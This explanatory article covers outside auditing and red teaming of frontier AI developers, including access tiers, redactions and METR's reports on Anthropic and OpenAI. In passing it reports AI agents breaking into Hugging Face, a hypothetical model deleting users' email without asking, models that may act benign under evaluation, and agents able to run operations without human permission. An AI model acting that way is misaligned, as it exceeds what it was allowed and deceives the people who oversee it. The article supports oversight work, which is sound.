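# Oversight of AI developers by competing independent auditors and red teams

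## Who examines AI developers from outside, and what do they do?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Before releasing a model, such a company tests, among other things, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards hold. The company then decides, mostly on its own evidence, whether to release the model. Since 2023, outside bodies have checked parts of this work, attacked the models to find faults, and occasionally argued that a company made the wrong decision. A monitor is any such body, whether a non-profit research group, a firm, a government institute, a university team or a campaign group. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws on outside checks, estimates that a few dozen organisations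 worldwide do evaluations, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Developers let outsiders examine them partly to avoid fooling themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that a company that grades its own tests may confirm what it already believes. Developers also have a financial reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company with a credible audit can show it to large customers and insurers, or to a court that asks whether it took reasonable care. Another reason is political. Companies pitch outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

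Governments want to know what AI models can do, but most struggle to hire and keep enough specialists to find out alone. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that private bodies do most of the auditing, while public authorities set the rules and punish negligent auditors.

Critics point to a conflict of interest, since the same company sets the launch date and judges whether the model is safe to launch. Making the company publish more would help only up to a point, because some details would be useful to attackers and others take an expert to interpret. So someone outside the company has to examine the model on the public's behalf. A confidential review can be enough for a developer that wants a second opinion, but not for these critics.

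### Audits, evaluations and red teams

People in the field use "verification," "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, and what a law or pledge requires can depend on which one its drafters meant. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming that a particular claim is true, for example that a training run used as much computing power as the company reported. Evaluation is broader and includes any test or study of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information uses both to check whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. The definition includes practices because a company can cause harm with a model it never releases (a thief might copy it, for example), and no test of the public product would reveal that risk.

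Audits also differ in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and they think the top two are not yet feasible. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor has checked enough to rule out deception by the company about anything important.

A red team is a group of people who attack a system, with or without an invitation, to find faults before others do. Red teaming most resembles penetration testing in computer security, where testers look for failures that nobody thought to put on a checklist. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, observes that some people use the term for a broad exploration and others for a narrow test of one line of attack, so a rule requiring "red teaming" could produce either. Her team at a civil-society organisation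 sorted hundreds of assessments by how specific they were and how independent the assessor was. New York City's Local Law 144 is highly specific, requiring independent audits of automated hiring tools against a particular measure of bias. Such audits let people compare tools but are poor at finding forms of discrimination that nobody has thought to measure.

Auditors also sort work by who does it. The developer does first-party work, and a business partner with a stake in the result, such as a customer or an investor, does second-party work. Anyone else does third-party work. Some evaluators are hard to classify. The consulting firm Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models, but NPR notes that it also has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to get businesses using the company's tools, so it is not clearly a third party. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems, and a direct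 competitor doesn't fit well into any of the three categories.

### Checking claims, searching for faults, contesting decisions

Outside monitors do three different jobs, which produce very different results. Suppose a company called Larkfield is about to release a model, Larkfield 3. In its safety report, the company says the model refuses at least 99% of requests for dangerous biological help, based on 2,000 test questions, and concludes that the risk of release is low.

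An auditor checking the claim asks for the test records. She counts 1,962 refusals, or 98.1%, and notices that 600 of the questions are rewordings of others. She concludes that the claimed figure is wrong by about a percentage point and that the evidence for "low" is weaker than it looked. Because she checks only what Larkfield claimed, she learns nothing about other matters.

A red team ignores the report and uses the model for two weeks. It discovers that Larkfield 3, when managing someone's email, sometimes deletes messages without asking. Larkfield had made no claim about this behavior because nobody there had thought of it. The red team produces a list of the faults it finds. An empty list would have been hard for Larkfield to interpret, because it could mean either that the model was sound or that the red team hadn't searched hard enough.

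A campaign group then reads both documents and accepts every number in them. It argues that 38 dangerous answers in 2,000 are too many for a product with millions of users, and that Larkfield should wait. Larkfield replies that the same information is in textbooks and that researchers need the model now. More testing might narrow the disagreement, but they could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the release, because they weigh the harms and benefits differently.

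There are real examples of all three jobs. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because Anthropic had read too much into a survey with problems of sample size and framing. This finding concerns the argument, and the conclusion might still be true. As an example of fault-finding, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team discovered two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses new to the company.

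Most people who object to a release can only publicize their objections, but California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### The monitors

The most prominent monitors are research groups, many of them non-profits. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies what models can do on their own and whether developers' arguments about risk are sound. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, Apollo tested it for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with earlier OpenAI models, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*. Transluce, a non-profit, is looking for gaps in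 OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. SecureBio covers biological risks.

Among commercial firms, Goodfire makes tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and is using them at OpenAI to examine models during training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro, so it is closer to consulting than auditing, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, plans to do work for Anthropic that includes evaluations and adversarial testing. Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs safety tests on AI agents.

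Two government institutes do much of the official testing: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities. Both work with developers under voluntary agreements. Brundage and colleagues record that developers have fixed safety problems the institutes found in testing before release. These fixes are perhaps the best early evidence that outside testing makes a difference.

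Other organisations work on how audits should be done. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to argue for independent audits and design them. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve groups, promotes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations.

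Watchdogs and academics mostly work without inside access to developers. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, sends developers a questionnaire and publishes the answers. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs as testers of its models. A questionnaire can embarrass a company that has nothing to report, but it provides no way to check the answers. University researchers often study the tests themselves. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, explains that testers have to read the whole record of what an AI agent did, because a correct final answer may hide a shortcut. Running a single agent through one security benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to the paper, which is a lot for a university group.

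Some people have held roles at several of these bodies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce. Dattani also co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's funders. Some overlap is probably unavoidable in such a small field, but it means there are likely fewer separate viewpoints than organisations.

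### From informal pilots to embedded assessors

Outside testing of frontier models before release began on a small scale around the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, when OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team also tested Anthropic's Claude. METR later described this work as "informal pilots" or research collaborations, and said that neither model should be regarded as audited, because some observers had taken the work for auditing. The testers had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what they found. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect the release. In OpenAI's case, the testers could not train the model further to see what it might become capable of, and they never had access to the version released to the public.

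Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists five kinds of audit, covering the model, the design of its training, its deployment, security, and the governance of the institutions involved. It also warns that audits could create false confidence or serve as "safety washing", and that auditors' recommendations would need a regulator's authority behind them.

By mid-2025 OpenAI was giving outside testers the final release candidates as well as early versions, which fixed one of the problems with outside testing in 2023. But Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user, and concluded that full auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. They did see the beginnings of it in METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, because METR examined the company's written case for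 safety, whereas earlier outside work had mostly tested models.

In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR had more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the break-in and had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

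On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which its models advance. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that his first step was to bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge, and both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment. Six METR staff were working inside Anthropic by 15 October. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors, on terms that vary by assessor.

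Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and says that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Both points seem right. Outside examination has expanded greatly since the pilots of 2023, but the developers have set the pace and chosen the monitors.

### What a monitor needs

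When Anthropic announced METR's arrival, it set out four conditions for evaluating a frontier developer: expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes knowing how a test can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), independent evaluators cannot hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), they must also have access to the model and to information about how the company trained it and how the safeguards work, and be free to publish their observations without prior restriction. The testers of 2023 met perhaps two of these conditions.

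More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking each developer to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and encourage them to say where they disagree. The signatories also want protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight when making decisions.

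Even the four basic conditions are hard to meet together. People with the expertise have usually spent their careers near the companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear plants and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that such experts and the companies will probably have crossed paths. Bogen argues that people with no tie to a company are free to criticise it but often cannot see the systems they would need to examine. The more a company shows its monitors, the more of what they learn is secret. A person familiar with past negotiations says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that information a developer guards as intellectual property can also bear on a model's risk, and that the two sides end up arguing over what to black out.

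## What can an auditor see inside a developer, and what may it publish?

An inside assessment has roughly five stages. The outside team and the company first agree on a scope, meaning the questions the team will try to answer. The company then gives the team access to some of its models, records and staff. The team writes a private report, the company marks what it wants redacted, or removed before publication, and the team publishes the rest. Most disputes are about redactions, but a company that wanted to hide something would do better to keep it out of the scope, because the team would then never see the evidence.

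### Why testing a finished model is not enough

Auditing from inside a developer takes far more time and negotiation than testing a model from outside. Until recently, outside evaluators could often test only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three things that such tests miss.

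An audit that covers only released models misses what happens before release. Developers use new models internally, often long before the public gets them, and a model with aims of its own could do damage during that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. METR made a similar argument in a January 2025 note on why models can be dangerous before public deployment. Apollo adds that tests of final versions could not have caught the behavior behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because that behavior arose much earlier in development.

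An auditor who tests only the model also misses how the company manages it. Much of the risk depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs AI agents, and on what the staff do when an alarm goes off. A model that is fairly safe at a careful company could be dangerous at a careless one, and an auditor couldn't tell which kind of company had built it by questioning the model.

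Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behavior. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear benign in evaluations and behave differently once deployed. Evaluators therefore want "white-box" access, which lets them examine what happens inside the model as well as its answers. They also want its raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) had already argued for white-box methods more generally, because studying inputs and outputs can establish that a model does something but not why.

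Apollo wants to be an embedded assessor, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the first two arguments still look strong. Evaluation awareness is a weaker reason for embedding assessors, since a company could give remote testers white-box access, and a model may recognise a test even when someone runs it on site. However, an embedded assessor can more easily get the record of the model's ordinary work outside tests.

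### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on the idea that an auditor who sees more can conclude more. They want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with staff, with more access at higher levels. To see the difference between levels, suppose our imaginary company Larkfield claims to monitor every AI agent it runs internally.

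At AAL-1, the auditor might conclude that the monitoring software catches bad behavior in the logs Larkfield gave her, but she has only the company's word that she received all of them. Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

At AAL-2, she sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and considers risks across the whole company. She might pick the logs herself, interview the engineers and read the notes of the meeting where managers discussed the last alarm. She could then say whether the monitoring works in practice. She would still be assuming that nobody had hidden a group of agents from her. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

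An AAL-3 auditor assumes less and covers all relevant systems, processes and risks. At Larkfield she might compare the company's list of agents with records from its computing hardware to see whether any unlisted agents are running. At AAL-4 her conclusion would hold even if Larkfield had tried to fool her. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to run pilots at these two levels to speed up development of the missing methods.

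Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions, whatever its level, can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to withdraw the conclusion automatically if any assumption stops being true. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, conduct further reviews after major releases or incidents, and use automated checks for the parts that change fastest.

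### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the period from 16 February to 16 March. It assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, whether or not they release them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR combined this with its own tests of public models, published literature, and the results of a red-team exercise at Anthropic.

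METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information, but no company had the right to approve the final text. METR calls this a meaningful improvement over some earlier agreements, which required it to submit evaluation reports for approval.

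METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to act against their developers. It concluded that they could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those operations highly robust.

METR is unusually frank about the flaws in the process. Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its information. So a reader can't tell whether METR began with these four companies or with more. There is no evidence that any company withdrew, but readers wouldn't expect to see any if one had. A company with bad results would have had the most reason to withdraw, and the public would most want to hear about that company.

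The redactions are also hard to see. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. It says the report leaves out several interesting details that supported its key claims, without noting their removal. Readers therefore cannot assume that a passage with no marked redaction is complete.

METR also left out some unflattering claims, which it says were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. Those would be good reasons to cut any claim, but METR mentions the omissions while explaining how its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. Because of the same need, it offered the silent exit and contested fewer redactions than it might have. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

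None of this gives much reason to doubt the headline finding, which METR stands by. It matters more to anyone who wants to know which of the four companies is the most dangerous. A customer or legislator would ask that first, but METR designed the report not to reveal it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in the autumn

The embedded assessments of autumn 2026 give outsiders more time inside Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms that the companies negotiated privately. In mid-October Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Later that week Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR, and a person familiar with the talks said that the company had recently become more open. It is hard to know whether the publicity had anything to do with the change.

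Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. A first-tier evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A second-tier evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may dispute in public. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. This comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because a bank doesn't choose its regulator.

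OpenAI made a separate agreement with each of its four assessors. Apollo Research published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, is the main source on METR and Goodfire. Several agreements cover checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks.

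| Arrangement | People and duration | Systems and records | Talking to staff | Company veto | Redactions | Right to describe limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Unclear | Narrow; SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Unclear | Yes | Anthropic must approve the whole text | Unclear |
| Anthropic, second tier | Unclear | More than in the first tier | Unclear | No | Yes | Can dispute redactions publicly |
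| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six people; duration unclear | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Yes |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people; four months | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring systems | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved | Not over conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes |
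| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear | Unclear | Confidential information | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Number unclear; six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety documents | Only approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | Only over results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes |
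| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Confidential information | Unclear |

The third tier at Anthropic allows the most access, but it has limits. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives nearly the same list as grounds for redaction. Both accounts can be right, because people with desks and laptops inside a company will sometimes see things they were not supposed to.

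SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish anything. There is a good case for keeping some details of biological risks secret, but Anthropic could protect those details with redactions, as it does with METR. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review.

At OpenAI, most of the limits on auditors concern scope. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls, that strong evaluations do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and specific models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run.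 Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than what METR had proposed. METR had said that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Critics complain most about access to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots." If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation, which may deter employees who have something awkward to report.

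Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees, even in approved conversations, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Such a rule is sensible because what people say in casual conversation sometimes turns out to be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, argued that outsiders with a narrow assignment cannot serve the purpose of embedded auditing and that they need the access of real employees, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.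 There is therefore little dispute that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised in September, but there is disagreement about whether it is making progress toward it. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to follow its pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Can OpenAI suppress an unfavourable finding?

Accounts of the agreements differ on how much control OpenAI has. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. UA.News reports the same three grounds but adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it could be unfavourable.

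According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable." OpenAI has also said that assessors can publish after it redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI can therefore remove the evidence for an unfavorable conclusion if that evidence is confidential, which would leave readers to take the conclusion on trust.

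The promise may be hard to enforce. Suppose Apollo discovers that a new training method makes models more deceptive. The finding would be unfavourable to OpenAI, and a description of the method would be confidential. OpenAI could redact the description in good faith or use confidentiality as an excuse to hide the finding, and the page would look the same either way. To guard against this, Apollo has the right to explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of the pilot.

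Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it has accepted a restriction that Apollo has not announced. It will examine at least one internal-only model, but it is not allowed to publish any results, good or bad, about such models. This is a serious limit, because risks that arise before release are one of the main reasons to audit inside a developer. The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, and it will report publicly which of its requests OpenAI declined.

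These terms are still better than what came before, because Apollo and Transluce will write their own reports. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, which it wrote itself and published alongside new models.

### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of a long study inside Anthropic, with some of the evidence redacted. The study aimed to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's own research and development. If AI speeds up AI research a great deal, dangerous capabilities could arrive suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them.

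From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

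The estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent growth look too steep. Another is that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

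METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 2 is large. Employees may be overestimating, or they may be speeding up work that was not holding the research back. Either way, it is a good reason not to rely on staff estimates of their own productivity.

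The doubling applies to "well-specified tasks", which a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR might be overstating the acceleration if progress on messier work has been slower. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also had some disagreements, and that the redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates.

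Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

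Redaction limits readers most clearly on the question of whether AI R&D will keep accelerating. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. Readers therefore have little means of testing METR's opinion on perhaps the most important point in the study. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

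Even so, the public learned things that it could not have learned from outside, including some about unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's internal models make it hard to believe that the recent progress was a single jump with no lasting change of pace, an explanation that the public models alone would allow.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, the company's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that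 "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic's right to redact did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome verdict, either in this case or in May, when METR published its critical review of the February risk report along with an updated version that took account of changes the company planned to make.

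The November study was not conducted under the terms of Anthropic's third tier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said that the study began well before the embedded program and is separate from it. Anthropic could redact anything non-public in this study, whereas the new terms let it redact only narrow categories of information. It isn't clear whether those categories would cover an explanation of what is speeding up the research, though "model architecture" might cover some of it. METR and Anthropic will probably have to resolve this in a later report.

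### The case for secrecy, and the answers to it

In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. The information was commercially sensitive, he said, and publishing it could give other developers "a roadmap" to "go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing their benefits and drawbacks.

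The second reason is serious. If a particular technique is doubling the speed of AI research, describing it would speed up every other laboratory, which people who fear rapid progress should especially want to avoid. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have removed for safety alone.

Developers also worry that each outside team with access could leak their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation has to protect the privacy of both sides. They point out that an evaluator needs to keep some test questions from the developer, because a test loses much of its value once the developer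 has seen it.

Apollo Research has proposed that an independent third party review a developer's sensitive material and report only its conclusion. This would make the developer's claims more credible without exposing the material. Financial auditors do much the same when they publish an opinion on a company's accounts and keep their working papers private.

This works well when any competent reader of the evidence would reach the same conclusion, but less well for the November study. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR could be honest and still have misread it. Brinsa's complaint that the public got the verdict without the evidence therefore doesn't depend on suspecting METR of dishonesty.

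A company can let more people see the evidence without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. Transluce's arrangement with the OpenAI Foundation's committee is a modest version of this. It would be more convincing if some of the additional readers had no connection to the company. A second outside team could read what Anthropic redacted in November and publish only whether it agreed with METR, which would give other developers no roadmap.

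## What can outsiders test without the developer's permission?

Anyone with an account can test a released model. Many monitors work this way, some because no developer has invited them and others because they prefer not to depend on an invitation. They choose their own questions, and no company can redact their findings. But they have little more access than a customer, so they mostly do evaluations or red teaming.

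### What outsiders can reach

Besides the models, outsiders can study the documents that companies publish and the complaints that users make. Complaints can be useful evidence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on inspections in other industries, including a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about the state of their streets, so a monitor that waits for complaints will probably miss some of the people with the most problems to report.

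Some models are free to download, and researchers can attack them on their own computers without needing an account that the developer could suspend. Partly for this reason, outside researchers in 2024 worked mostly on Meta's Llama models and on OpenAI's popular products. This allocates scrutiny poorly, because the easiest model to study may not be the most dangerous.

Outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps to itself, and this became a much bigger limitation in 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that companies judged such abilities too consequential for unrestricted release. When Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, which would have cut short any month-long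 test by an outsider.

Cost is another obstacle, because good models now get nearly full marks on many older tests and outsiders have to build harder ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a responsible "hard mode" version of one security test would require buying information about unpublished vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Information about a single vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the governments of Russia and North Korea are among the other bidders.

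### The safe-harbour proposal

A developer's terms of service usually forbid customers to make a model produce dangerous or abusive material, which is what a red team has to try to do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found such terms at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies. They also knew of researchers who had lost their accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist without warning or explanation for investigating whether its image generator plagiarised.

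A company could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical protections. OpenAI has already accused the New York Times of hacking because the newspaper researched OpenAI's model for a copyright case.

It is hard to know how much research these threats prevent, because researchers who give up on a project don't publish papers about it. Longpre and colleagues relied largely on informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with their research, and they acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone the risks deterred. They still report that researchers have an incentive to pick less provocative subjects, such as testing text instead of images.

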